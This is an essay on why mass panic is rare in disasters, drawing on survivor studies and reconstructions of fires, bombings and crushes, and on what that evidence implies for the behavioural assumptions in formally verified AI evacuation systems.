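# The rarity of mass panic in disasters and what it means for behavioural models and safety guarantees

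## What "mass panic is rare" means

Mass panic is the supposed tendency of people in sudden danger to flee without regard for others, and for this behaviour to spread through most of the crowd. Social scientists have studied disasters since the 1940s and have seldom found anything like this. People in fires, floods and bombings usually feel afraid, but they try to find out what is happening, look for the people they came with and help whoever is nearby. Quite often they leave too late.

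In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), the sociologist Quarantelli summed up some four decades of this work, including more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, which he had co-founded. He concluded that wild flight, aimless running and hysterical breakdown are extremely rare, and perhaps absent, in community disasters, meaning events such as floods that disrupt a whole town. The few people who do flee in panic do not run for long or go far. Quarantelli added that the circumstances behind such flight are more likely to occur together in a nightclub or hotel fire, where someone might want an automated system to direct the evacuation.

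Many people expect mass panic in disasters. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes films such as *Independence Day* and *Armageddon*, in which people climb over friends, family and strangers to save themselves. Many officials believe something similar. Researchers call this a disaster myth, meaning a widely held belief about behaviour in disasters that research contradicts. Another is the expectation of general looting.

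"Rare" here means roughly that experienced investigators looked for mass panic in hundreds of disasters and nearly always found no clear case. Nobody has a rate for it. Clarke concedes that its rarity can't be proved statistically without a full survey of disasters, and relies instead on a letter from Quarantelli, who could think of only "a very few marginal instances" in nearly 700 field studies. Quarantelli spent a career looking, so his testimony carries weight, but it doesn't give a frequency. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, also cautions that most of the field studies come from the United States.

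### Four things people call panic

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "panic". After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a fire official reported "absolute unrestrained panic" in the damaged building. In the same statement, which Auf der Heide reproduces, the official went on to describe difficulty keeping people from going in. In everyday speech "panic" can mean fear, fast flight, flight that disregards others, or a deadly crush, and people readily take evidence of one for evidence of another.

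The oldest meaning of "panic" is fear. The word comes from the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly cause overwhelming terror where no threat existed, and Quarantelli (2001) notes in *The Sociology of Panic* that one family of definitions still equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. But fear does not determine what a person does next. After an airliner broke open and caught fire at Little Rock in 1999, one survivor told investigators that "panic set in". By Clarke's account, the same man then described working with several others to widen a hole in the fuselage and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out ahead of him.

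Fast flight is just as ambiguous, because an observer cannot tell from someone's speed whether that person would stop to help a child. Television showed crowds running from the collapsing towers of the World Trade Center in 2001, and it is hard to see what else they should have done. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, notes that rushing for the exit may likewise be the only rational course in a burning building.

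The research finding concerns panic flight in the strict sense, in which people disregard their usual ties and rules and attend only to their own escape. The standard example is a parent who abandons a young child. Mass panic is the further claim that panic flight spreads through a crowd and becomes its typical response to danger. Someone can therefore accept that a few people in a fire behave ruthlessly and still reject mass panic. The sociologists William Feinberg and Norris Johnson complained that writers on the subject rarely make clear whether "mass panic" means many individual panics added together or a property of the crowd as a whole. The expected number of people who panic is the same whether each person in a hall independently has a one-in-twenty chance of panicking or the entire hall has a one-in-twenty chance of panicking together, but the two cases require quite different exits.

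A crowd crush is injury or death from pressure in a very dense crowd, and it can happen without panic. In December 1979, eleven people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 8,000 people were waiting at a building that did not have room for so many to wait at once. After the doors opened, about 25 people fell. Those nearby formed a human cordon to try to protect them, but people further back could not see what had happened and kept pushing forward. Clarke attributes the trampling to ignorance rather than panic, and the deaths to the building and its management.

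### From the irrational crowd to panic flight

The idea that crowds make people irrational is older than any systematic study of disasters. Gustave Le Bon, a late nineteenth-century French writer hostile to democracy and the labour movement, held that people in a crowd lose their individuality and their capacity to reason. He believed that suggestion and contagion fuse them into a single mental state. Le Bon wrote little about panic, but later writers could easily apply his theory to disasters such as building fires. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) traces his influence through several generations of sociology.

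In *The Group Mind* (1920), the psychologist William McDougall called panic "the crudest and simplest example of collective mental life" and proposed a mechanism for it. He doubted Le Bon's comparison with hypnosis and offered a simpler explanation, that the sight and sound of fear in one person directly excite fear in another. In his example, a few people near the stage of a theatre see flames. Their neighbours cannot see the flames, but they see the frightened faces, hear the screams and become afraid themselves. Their expressions then frighten the first group further, and fear keeps rising until the impulse to flee suppresses courtesy, courage and self-restraint, and men trample women and children to get out. McDougall allowed that a few conspicuously calm people could break this loop. His account is vivid and the mechanism is coherent, but in this passage he names no actual fire and gives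 no figures for how many people panicked.

Quarantelli's 1954 article on the nature and conditions of panic kept the idea that panic flight occurs but dropped the idea that crowds in danger normally behave this way. In panic flight, people set aside ordinary social relationships and think only of getting themselves away, until they believe they are out of danger. Quarantelli called this behaviour nonsocial and non-rational, but not antisocial, because people in flight ignore others without wishing to harm them. He described the nonsocial phase as rare and brief.

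Later researchers rejected even this picture of the person in flight. Jonathan Sime, who studied the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre, found that people's ties to others strongly influenced which exit they chose, and that they tended to move as groups. This is affiliative behaviour, in which people in danger move towards familiar people and places, even when doing so delays their escape. Mawson built a general theory on it, arguing that people typically respond to threat by seeking out the familiar rather than by fighting or fleeing, and that those who do flee are also heading towards something. Johnson and Feinberg found that roles and family ties held during a nightclub fire that killed more than 160 people. John Drury and colleagues interviewed survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found that the common danger had created a shared social identity, so that strangers came to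 feel like members of one group. Aguirre concludes from this body of work that evacuation is social behaviour throughout, and that the evidence does not support the older emphasis on self-centred flight.

Some of this argument does not contradict Quarantelli. Evidence that most people in a deadly fire stayed with their families does not refute his description of the few who did not. Mawson's theory does challenge that description directly, but Mawson also grants that people may first respond to sudden danger by simply escaping, then search for relatives immediately afterwards. This concession barely weakens his theory for floods, but in a room that fills with smoke within a minute, the first response may be the only one that matters.

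Quarantelli also changed his view. By 1993 he thought it arguable that people reason more consciously in disasters than in daily life, where they make most decisions by habit. In the letter to Clarke he abandoned "panic" as a scientific concept and called it a label from popular speech.

### The conditions for panic flight

If panic flight happens at all, it should happen under particular circumstances. Auf der Heide lists four that must usually be present together:

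- people perceive an immediate threat of entrapment in a confined space;
- the escape routes appear to be closing quickly;
- flight seems to be the only way to survive;
- nobody is available to help.

The listed conditions include some hope of escape. People who see no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine or miners behind a collapse, tend not to panic, because there is nowhere to run. On this account, panic flight happens when escape still looks possible but soon won't be. Few disasters put many people in that position at once, which is the usual explanation of why panic flight is rare.

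The explanation is sensible, but people do not always panic when the conditions are met, and they sometimes panic when they are not. Mawson examined an older and stricter theory, in which two beliefs, that great danger is at hand and that the exits are few or closing, are each necessary for group flight and together sufficient. They are not both necessary, because soldiers have fled in open country with unlimited room to run, sometimes only because they saw others running. Nor are they sufficient. When adults in one set of studies from 1951 learned that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent, only 12% to 25% fled. (Most of the others made aimless and irrelevant movements, so this is evidence against flight but hardly evidence of composure.) The Station nightclub fire of 2003 in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people, seems to have met every condition on the list,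 yet Aguirre and colleagues found no consistent sign of irrational panic flight there. Part of their case is that the bodies bore no marks of blows, which is evidence against fighting at the exits but much weaker evidence about whether people ignored each other, since running past someone causes no injury.

One count did find substantial panic. The researcher D. D. Smith happened to be at the Tower of London on 17 July 1974 when a bomb exploded in a room holding about 80 people. After observing the response and interviewing survivors, Smith concluded that 20 of them had panicked and another 20 had acted in a confused manner. This is a single case that relies on one observer's judgement of what counts as panic, and Smith also saw groups telling their members to stop dashing for the door. Still, a quarter of the room is not a negligible minority. The conditions are best read as raising the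 probability of panic flight by an amount that nobody has measured well.

### Whether the finding is true by definition

A sceptic can object that panic is rare only because researchers define it too narrowly. CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from the international association of fire and rescue services, collects several definitions. One is a reaction of terror, confusion and irrational behaviour. Johnson defines panic as selfish competition that social and cultural constraints no longer control. The psychologist John Keating lists four elements: hope of escape through dwindling resources, contagion, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and illogical responses. Auf der Heide requires irrational, groundless or hysterical flight with "complete disregard for others". By that definition, a man who shoves three strangers aside and then waits for his sister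 has not panicked. With enough such requirements, panic will always be rare, but its rarity will reflect the definition rather than how people behave. A loose definition is no more informative, because if intense fear is enough, nearly everyone in a serious fire panics.

Mawson argues that "panic" is an arbitrary label. Observers usually decide in hindsight that a crowd panicked, especially when many people died, and behaviour that looks excessive to them may not have seemed excessive to the people involved. If the label is arbitrary, so is a sociologist's judgment that a crowd did not panic.

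It is better to count what people did than to argue about the word "panic", because the counts are the same under any definition. In the 1965 Denver flood, 92% of the families who evacuated left together. Peter Wood gathered accounts from more than 2,000 people in 952 building fires and found that about 5% had done something that increased their own risk. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas in 1961, newspapers reported 100,000 people fleeing "in near panic", while 70–80% of the people on Galveston Island stayed where they were. Researchers can also count pushing, and they do find some. In the nightclub fire that Johnson studied, people shoved, yelled and jumped over tables once smoke reached the room and the exits jammed.

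They are also enough to reject the popular picture as an account of what people typically do. If mass panic were the normal response, families would scatter, strangers would seldom help each other, and the main difficulty would be holding people back. In practice, the difficulty is more often getting people to leave. The objection still applies to the last seconds at a blocked exit. Few people who were there survive to describe them, and whether two or three shoves count as "panic" can still depend on the researcher's definition. It is better to ask how many people pushed in those seconds, how hard, and whom they left behind.

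### Safety guarantees and the people in them

Anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee about an evacuation has to face such questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in safety-critical roles should carry a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment and of how the system's actions change it. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes must not happen, or how rarely they may. The verifier checks, ideally by formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof holds only relative to that model, so if the model is wrong about something that matters, people can die even though the proof is valid.

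Suppose a system controls the signs, doors and loudspeakers in a railway station. A specification might require that, in at least 999 fires out of 1,000, nobody is still on a platform when smoke makes it unsurvivable. Without a world model, a verifier could check only the system's own outputs, for example that no sign ever points to a locked door. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that people will get out. After the system lights a sign or plays a message, the outcome depends on whether people believe it, how long they take to start moving, which exit they choose, and whether they turn back for a friend. The world model therefore has to include people and a behavioural assumption, which is what the model assumes about how they will act, including the probability of each response.

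Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many world models will have to include human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can write a model of it that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The designer doesn't need to know exactly what a passenger will do, but still has to decide which behaviours to include. If the set leaves out panic flight, the guarantee does not cover a room like the one at the Tower of London. If it allows everyone to flee in panic at once, there may be no evacuation plan that meets the specification. If it leaves out passengers who hear the alarm and keep waiting for the train, it omits one of the most common responses that disaster researchers have recorded.

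## What survivors report

A designer deciding which behaviours belong in such a set needs to know how often each one occurs, and most of the evidence comes from asking survivors. Survivors can usually say whom they left with and what they did before leaving. They are less reliable about who pushed whom in a doorway, and the people who died there left no accounts. These limitations matter much more in some disasters than in others.

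### Bombed cities and field studies

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, begun in 1944 to study the effects of air attack, became an early large test of whether extreme danger makes civilians panic. Its researchers covered German and Japanese cities, including some hit by firestorms or atomic bombs. According to Clarke, they recorded terror and anguish but little chaos, except for some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Aguirre adds that hysteria and flight were rare in Germany during the raids of 1944 and 1945, and that most people carried on in their communities and workplaces.

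This evidence is better than it might look, because the cities were surveyed for having been bombed, not for their residents' good conduct, and American investigators had little reason to flatter enemy civilians. *Public Panic and Morale*, which draws on restricted government investigations and intelligence reports about air raids on major British towns, also reports that panic was rare and arose in defined circumstances. Officials wrote the source documents for each other during the war, so later nostalgia about the Blitz cannot have influenced them.

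But a bombing campaign lasts for months, so people get used to the sirens and learn the way to the shelter. Their attendance at work is very weak evidence of how they behave in the first minute after a bomb lands. The Tokyo exception deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a firestorm closes some streets while others are still open, which is close to the situation in which disaster researchers themselves expect panic flight.

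The Disaster Research Center's field studies leave a similar gap. The Center sent teams to places recently struck by floods, earthquakes or tornadoes to interview people about what had happened. Much of this work concerned how organisations such as fire departments and hospitals coped. Clarke reports that the teams found neighbours did not turn on each other and people usually worked together to repair the damage. But the Center chose disasters its researchers wanted to understand, rather than a random sample of all emergencies, and hardly anyone in a town wrecked by a tornado has to compete with others to get through a jammed exit.

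### The World Trade Center

Researchers studying the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 had a list of the people who worked in the buildings, which is not available for most disasters. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) reported on the evacuation for the official US investigation in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*. They drew names at random from the list of badge holders for each tower and completed 803 telephone interviews, about 400 per tower, so percentages for a single tower have a margin of error of at most five percentage points. They also held 225 face-to-face interviews, averaging about two hours, for which they sought out people a random sample might miss, such as floor wardens, people with impaired mobility, survivors from near the impact floors, and relatives who had spoken by telephone to someone inside. They ran five or six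 focus groups (the investigators give both numbers) on narrower questions, and collected further accounts from emergency calls and more than 700 published interviews.

The investigators estimated that 17,400 people, give or take 1,180, were in the two towers when the first aircraft struck. Between 2,146 and 2,163 of them died, so about seven in eight escaped. Survival depended far more on people's location than on their behaviour. In the north tower, the impact destroyed every stairwell and lift down to floor 92, and nobody above the 91st floor got out. About 1,500 occupants of that tower died, only 107 of them on lower floors. In the south tower, about 630 died, and only 11 of them had started below the 78th floor, the lowest floor the second aircraft hit.

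Most people waited before leaving. In the north tower, the median wait was three minutes for survivors between the ground and floor 76, and five minutes for those on floors 77 to 91, closest to the damage. In *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011) asked 1,444 evacuees whether they had gathered belongings, looked for other people, telephoned, finished a piece of work or changed shoes before leaving. Evacuation time was associated with such delaying behaviour and with following a group or a leader who emerged on the spot, among other factors. Only 20% of the respondents had known what to do when the alarm sounded.

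People at the World Trade Center had been slow to leave before. In August 1977 someone telephoned a specific bomb threat to a television station at 9:45 a.m., but the evacuation of the towers began only after noon. Many people were reluctant to go even then, because employers had docked their wages after earlier evacuations. After the 1993 bombing, firefighters found workers still at their desks six hours after the first order to leave. Aguirre and two colleagues found that in the 1993 evacuation, members of work groups who knew and cared about each other took the longest to start leaving.

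Averill and colleagues built causal models of the 2001 delay. In the north tower, the best predictors were the floor people were on, whether they met signs of danger such as smoke or damage, and whether they looked for more information, which sociologists call milling. The same factors mattered in the south tower, where people who felt in immediate danger were also more likely to look for information. In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) analysed the telephone interviews using path analysis, which estimates how one factor works through another. They found that people took longer to leave if they thought the event was more serious, obtained more information or did more things before setting off.

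In survivors' accounts, seeing smoke is linked to leaving late. If fear sent people straight to the exits, those who sensed the most danger should have left soonest. Survivors may shade their accounts to look calm, but it is hard to see how that would produce this link. The link is probably partly due to the delay itself, since people who stay longer have more time to see smoke, hear news and become alarmed.

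Averill and colleagues report longer delays on higher floors, which fits the medians, but Kuligowski and Mileti report longer delays on lower floors. Perhaps people higher up waited longer because they encountered more damage, and the effect of height reverses once a model accounts for that damage. The effect of height is therefore still unsettled for anyone who wants to use these delays in an evacuation model.

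Survivors describe the stairs as mostly orderly. In a study that Aguirre summarises, Connell analysed first-person newspaper accounts and found that people moved in single file, did not cut in, and passed information and supplies up and down the line. When Averill and colleagues asked what had helped, people most often mentioned co-workers, emergency responders and the glowing markings in the stairwells. But Clarke quotes a construction worker who had been on the 34th floor as saying, "We hit the stairwell; it was a mass panic." Clarke also mentions a few reports of trampling, which he calls unusual.

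This evacuation is strong evidence that people delay and help each other, but much weaker evidence about what they do when the exit jams. The towers were less than half full, so the stairs were crowded but the queue kept moving. Averill and colleagues estimated that about 14,000 people would have failed to get out if each tower had held 19,800. Panic flight is supposed to start when people believe their way out is about to close. Most people on the stairs had no reason to believe this, because the queue was moving and they did not know when the buildings would collapse.

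### The London bombings

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus. More than 15 minutes passed before professional help reached the survivors, most of whom were strangers to each other. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses and found that selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help was more common. Passengers shared water, lifted people who could not walk and tied tourniquets. Some worked together to remove the train doors, and people left in an orderly way.

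The researchers attribute this to shared social identity. After the explosions, many passengers thought they might still die, and this common fate led them to show strangers the concern that people normally reserve for their own group. The theory accounts for help between people who have never met, which affiliative behaviour such as family loyalty cannot explain.

In London, the evidence for the theory is a link between people's reports of unity and their reports of helping. *Everyone for themselves* (Drury, 2009) looked for the same link in interviews with 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including the Hillsborough stadium disaster, the Bradford football stadium fire and a stadium crush in Accra. Most of those who had identified strongly with the people around them reported giving help, while only a minority of the others did. The sample is small, and someone who remembers an event as a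 time of togetherness will probably mention both the unity and the help.

Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, describe better evidence from a survey of a representative sample of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. People with more exposure to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate, and those with a stronger sense of common fate identified more with other survivors. That identification predicted giving emotional support. It also predicted expecting support from others, which in turn predicted joining in practical work for the community. Common fate had no direct link to helping, as the theory predicts. However, a single survey can't establish the order of events, because helping a neighbour can also create the feeling of being one group.

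The theory allows for crowds whose members don't help each other. Only some of the London survivors described a sense of unity, and Drury, Carter and colleagues acknowledge that people in some evacuations have acted individually and failed to coordinate. So a model that replaces "everyone panics" with "everyone helps" would misrepresent this research too. The bombings also don't show how people behave when they compete for a closing exit, since many passengers had to wait in the trains before anyone could leave.

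### The bomb at the Tower of London

D. D. Smith's study of the 1974 bombing is harder to reconcile with this picture. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that evening that a bomb of 10 to 14 pounds had exploded without warning at the White Tower and had injured 37 people, and that one young woman had died (Hansard, 1974). The Irish News' *Tower of London bomb victim remembered on 50th anniversary of attack* (2024) gives a later figure of 41 severely injured, many of whom lost limbs, and describes the room as packed with tourists.

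Smith judged that a quarter of the 80 people in the room had panicked and that another quarter had acted in confusion. The 80 had come in 15 families and six groups of friends or acquaintances, and by Aguirre's summary Smith found panic in six of these 21 groups. Panic also seems to have spread from one group to another during an exchange between them. This is the closest thing in these studies to the contagion McDougall imagined, although it did not spread through the whole room. Smith concluded that people had followed a mixture of their ordinary rules and new ones they made up on the spot.

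Smith was there when the bomb went off, while investigators of other disasters usually arrive after survivors have had time to piece together a story, so the study deserves more weight than a single case normally would. This difference in timing also explains part of the contrast with London. Smith could classify people by what they did in the first seconds, but survivors' accounts cover the whole episode. Someone who ran for the door and then came back to bandage a stranger could count as panicking in the Tower study and as helping in the London one.

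The figure of one in four is still a poor estimate of how often people panic. The 80 people reacted as families and friends, not independently, so the sample is closer to 21 groups than to 80 individuals. If most of the injured were in that room, the bomb had hurt about half of the people whose behaviour Smith was judging, and someone who is deafened or bleeding may well move in ways that look irrational. Drury, Carter and colleagues also cite evidence that about 15% of people freeze in emergencies, so much confusion would not be surprising. It is also unclear how many of the 20 who panicked abandoned anyone, though even if only half did, that would be one in eight of the 80 people.

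### What testimony can hide

Survivors' accounts could miss panic among those who died, but the number of deaths limits how much they could miss. If everyone who died had been in panic flight and no survivor had, the share of people who panicked would equal the share who died. In the north tower, 107 of the roughly 7,500 people below the impact floors died, so the missing testimony could conceal panic in at most about 1.4% of them. In the Station nightclub fire, 100 of 465 people died, so the limit is more than a fifth. These are extreme upper limits, because survivors also saw what others did, and after a mass panic many would have reported being trampled or abandoned. Survivors' accounts could still miss panic among a few people at one blocked door, since everyone close enough to see it may have died. Investigators then have to work from the positions of the bodies and the layout of the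 building.

No one above the impact floors of the north tower survived to be interviewed. Averill and colleagues partly filled this gap with emergency calls and what relatives had heard by telephone. *Analysis of Egress From the World Trade Center Towers* (Peacock, Averill and Kuligowski, 2013) later examined where occupants had been when each aircraft struck. This evidence can establish where people were trapped, but not how they treated each other in their final moments.

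Survivor reports can also make people look quicker to leave than they were, because they exclude the dead. Over 90% of the south tower's survivors had started to leave before the second aircraft hit. But about a quarter of the people who had been above the 78th floor had not got below the impact zone by then, and few of them lived to report how long they had waited. Their testimony would probably have described delay rather than panic.

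Survivors also tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. People who escaped from the Station said that they had not panicked but that those around them had. Nearly four in five of the people in that building survived, so many of the "panicking" others must have been survivors too. Some probably concealed their own panic, and some probably used the word loosely about strangers. The BBC's *Is it right to say people caught in a terror scare 'panic'?* explains that one person who screams or tramples someone can lead others to say the whole crowd panicked. Accusations can also be false. Scientific American recounts that the sociologist Kathleen Tierney and colleagues investigated stories of brutality and mayhem after Hurricane Katrina and concluded that they were disaster myths. Some of the reported looting was people taking food for their families and neighbours when shops could not accept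 payment.

Survivors have a motive to leave out that they pushed past someone, but much less motive to leave out being pushed. Their reports of other people's selfish acts are therefore more informative than reports of their own kindness. The London researchers also had accounts from witnesses. Survivors could easily leave out a shove or a failure to stop for a stranger, but a general stampede would be hidden only if they also kept quiet about being pushed, because most people in it would have been both pushing and being pushed.

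The same worry applies to who agrees to talk. Gershon and colleagues used a convenience sample, in which 17% of respondents belonged to their company's fire safety team, and the London accounts were not a random sample either. Someone ashamed of what happened on a staircase may not volunteer to discuss it. The telephone interviews from the two towers are less prone to this problem because the investigators chose whom to call, although people could still decline to take part.

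Survivors mostly misremember times and details. Gershon and colleagues printed a timeline of the morning in their questionnaire to help people place what they remembered, but few people check the time between an explosion and reaching the stairs. The medians of three and five minutes could both be wrong by enough to matter to an engineer. People can also misremember the order of events, so someone who ran first and then searched for a friend may remember only the search. Researchers can check this against video where cameras were running. It is less plausible that hundreds of people separately forgot a mass panic. They might all have adopted the same public story, but Clarke notes that news coverage in 2001 often mentioned "chaos", so a story of panic was also available to them.

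The narrow range of countries studied limits how far anyone can generalise from the result, though it doesn't make studies of the World Trade Center more likely to have missed panic there. Most of the large studies come from the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, and Chile is the main exception in this report. Crowds elsewhere may face more locked exits or rougher policing. At a football stadium in Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and some 130 people died. Clarke rightly uses this case to argue that the word "panic" shifts blame onto the victims. It is also the sort of emergency for which there is the least interview research.

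### How many emergencies "rare" covers

Researchers must have studied only a tiny share of all emergencies, though nobody can say how tiny. The largest collection is the Disaster Research Center's nearly 700 field studies. Scientific American mentions an inventory by the disaster researcher Charles Fritz that covered 144 studies of peacetime disasters. These collections may overlap, so adding them together would not give a count of separate events.

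If researchers had drawn 700 emergencies at random and found no mass panic in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. For *n* cases with no mass panic, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The railway station specification in the previous section allows only one failure in 1,000 fires. If a single mass panic were enough to make an evacuation fail, 700 cases would be too few to show that the station meets its target.

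The real record is not a random sample, and Quarantelli allowed for a few exceptions. It also consists largely of disasters that gave people time and space. Suppose that only 20 of the 700 involved a crowded room, fast smoke and a jammed exit, and that none of those 20 showed mass panic. The upper limit on the rate of mass panic in such rooms would then be about 14%. The 20 is only an illustration, but the actual number of such cases matters more than the total when assessing a nightclub or a station. The claim that mass panic is rare is well supported for community disasters, where there are many cases and most people lived to describe them. Interviews alone cannot show that it is rare enough to ignore in crowded rooms where exits are becoming blocked.

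## Reconstructions of deadly fires, crushes and shipwrecks

Researchers cannot interview the dead about what they did, but for a few disasters they have other evidence, which may include records of who came with whom and where the bodies lay, film from inside the building, and floor plans on which survivors drew their escape routes. If panic flight occurs anywhere, it should occur in these disasters, because people were competing for too little space or too few exits. Panic flight here means competitive flight, in which people try to get out ahead of others and at their expense.

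### Summerland and the pull of familiar people

Fifty people died in August 1973 when fire swept through the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. Jonathan Sime used the fire to test two competing predictions. One was that people in danger think only of their own escape, so a family would split up as each member headed for the exit they could reach quickest. The other was that people in danger move towards those they know, so the family would leave together, even by a slower route. According to Aguirre, the results favoured the second prediction, and Sime concluded that attachment takes precedence over escape.

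Both theories predict that people will run, so the test doesn't depend on whether running counts as panic. But families usually sit together and so have the same nearest exit. Their leaving by the same door supports the affiliative theory only if someone passed a closer door to reach it or went to fetch somebody first.

In Mawson's broader theory of affiliative behaviour, people's response to danger depends on how severe it seems and whether their attachment figures (partners, parents, children, close friends) are nearby. The presence of these figures is calming, so people who are with their family tend to stay put or leave as a group. People who are alone or among strangers are more likely to flee. Flight should therefore be most intense when the danger is severe and attachment figures are elsewhere.

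Much of Mawson's evidence comes from wartime and from false reports of danger. During the bombing of London, children who stayed with a parent showed no particular distress even at extremely violent scenes, and serious disturbances appeared only in children separated from their parents. After Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, most of the frightened listeners who took it for news contacted relatives rather than fleeing. Most of those who fled had no family in the area or left only once their family had gathered.

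All of this evidence fits the theory, but none of it comes from people in a room with a jammed door, and a child's distress is different from flight. The theory is also hard to refute. If someone runs out of a burning theatre and then telephones home, supporters of either view could cite the case as support, because the person first fled and then affiliated. Nightclub fires offer a better test, because investigators can compare where people went with where their companions were.

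### The Beverly Hills Supper Club

On the evening of 28 May 1977, a wedding party left the Zebra Room, a small function room at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky. Staff found a fire there between 8:45 and 8:50. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) puts the emergency call at 9:01 and the fire department's arrival at 9:04. At about 9:06, an employee, Walter Bailey, went on stage in the Cabaret Room, down a long hall from the Zebra Room, and told the audience to leave. Firefighters were therefore outside before the people in the most crowded room had heard about the fire. Nobody walked out of that room after 9:20. Johnson and Feinberg studied the escape of 1,215 patrons from the Cabaret Room, where 164 people died. The fire marshal had approved the room for 617 people.

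Young used an archive that Johnson had assembled of 344 statements to the Kentucky State Police, questionnaires, and building plans on which survivors drew their routes. This material contains clear evidence of competition. Aguirre explains that shoving, yelling and jumping over tables broke out when locked doors turned some people back against those behind them. Even then, most people stayed orderly, and some patrons who had escaped went back into the burning building to look for relatives.

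In one questionnaire, 86% of respondents said an employee had helped them find the exit they used. Waiters told the police that they had gone back for the people at "their" tables. Young found seven employees who mentioned fetching their purses but not helping any patrons. Several were cocktail servers and one was a cashier, and Young suspects that staff who relied on tips from particular tables felt more responsible for the people sitting there. If that is right, people's jobs shaped their behaviour in the fire, much as family ties did.

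In *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, Johnson (1987) used the police records to test panic against a second explanation, which he called unregulated competition. In unregulated competition, people remain rational but come to believe that civility no longer applies and everyone may fight for a place. Johnson found support for neither. The competition that did develop stayed within ordinary rules, and people competed for the safety of their group rather than for individual advantage.

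That last finding is only partly reassuring. A man who shoves strangers aside to get his wife to the door has kept his social ties, but the strangers are no better off, and the pressure on the doorway is the same as if he had acted only for himself. The police also asked mainly about the day's events and fire precautions, so people had little reason to volunteer that they had shoved anyone. The records are good evidence that family ties and roles held during the fire, but weaker evidence of how hard people pushed.

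### The Station nightclub

People at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, had far less time. On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks ignited foam around the stage. According to Fahy (2013), in *The Station Nightclub Fire*, flames were visible on the wall after 9 seconds, the crowd began to react after 19, and the band stopped playing after 35. *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush* notes that the official investigation found that a crush had formed at the main exit within 90 seconds. At 1 minute 53 seconds, there was black smoke at the front door and people were piled up in the doorway.

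Fahy analysed police statements from 355 occupants, close to the total number of survivors. Forty-four (about 12%) said the crowd had pushed them, and 31 had been in the pile at the front door. Another 74 had fallen, been knocked over or dropped to the floor to breathe. The true share who were pushed is probably higher, since the police were preparing court cases and did not ask everyone the same questions. But a person in a packed corridor can't easily tell a deliberate shove from pressure that began several rows back.

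Survivors also changed their plans when an exit failed. Fahy counts 62 who tried the front door and could not get through it, of whom 34 then left by a window and 25 by another door. El-Tawil, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *A Computational Study of the Station Nightclub Fire Accounting for Social Relationships*, give the overall totals:

- 128 people escaped through the front entrance;
- 105 through windows, which people began to break after about 100 seconds;
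- 78 through the side door of the main bar;
- 24 through the door beside the stage, before fire blocked it;
- 17 through the kitchen.

El-Tawil and colleagues take this as proof that people did not blindly follow others to the main entrance. That seems right for those who got out, but the pile in the doorway shows that many people had chosen the same exit. Forty-one survivors in Fahy's sample helped, or tried to help, people at the front door or the windows, and six went back inside.

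One of Fahy's counts fits poorly with the affiliative theory. Among 153 survivors who had come with others, 124 were already with their group when the fire started. Of the other 29, 13 looked for at least some of their missing companions and 16, slightly more than half, left without looking. Survivors are a biased sample, because anyone who went further into the smoke to search was less likely to live to make a statement. Still, attachment clearly did not take precedence over escape for everyone.

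Ma, Wang and Larrañaga (2011), in *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters*, would probably call much of this panic. They define individual panic as disorganisation due to fear. Using that definition, they find it throughout major crowd disasters and think it contributes greatly to the deaths. Confusion in thick smoke surely leads to deaths, but it doesn't show whether people abandoned each other.

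### Crushes that begin without flight

A pile of bodies can form in a doorway when nobody is fleeing anything, even though it looks like the result of a stampede. Fans at The Who's 1979 concert in Cincinnati had no fire or other danger to flee, but that night Vale (1979) reported for the Associated Press, in *Stampede at concert kills 11*, that panicked fans had stampeded their way in.

The ticketing and the small number of open doors explain most of what happened. Only 3,578 of the 18,348 tickets were for reserved seats, according to US Deadly Events' *1979 — Dec 3, WHO Concert Crushing/Trampling, Riverfront Coliseum, Cincinnati OH-11*, which compiles extracts from a book and newspapers. Everyone else competed for places near the stage on a first-come basis, so people began arriving in the afternoon. By 7 p.m. the crowd at the entrance was packed so tightly that one person could not lift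 an arm to scratch his head. At about 7:30 staff opened two banks of doors, though the arena had more than a hundred doors. WCPO's *The Who* quotes a police officer named Menkhaus, who asked for every door to be opened and was told there were too few ticket takers and ushers.

Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, tested the stampede story against transcripts of interviews with patrons and police who had been on duty. People had tried to help others rather than charge over them to get in, and most of the competition came from people struggling to get out of the crush. One concertgoer did say that people kept walking over those who had fallen, because the crowd behind kept pushing. A police officer described people so tightly jammed that they passed out without falling.

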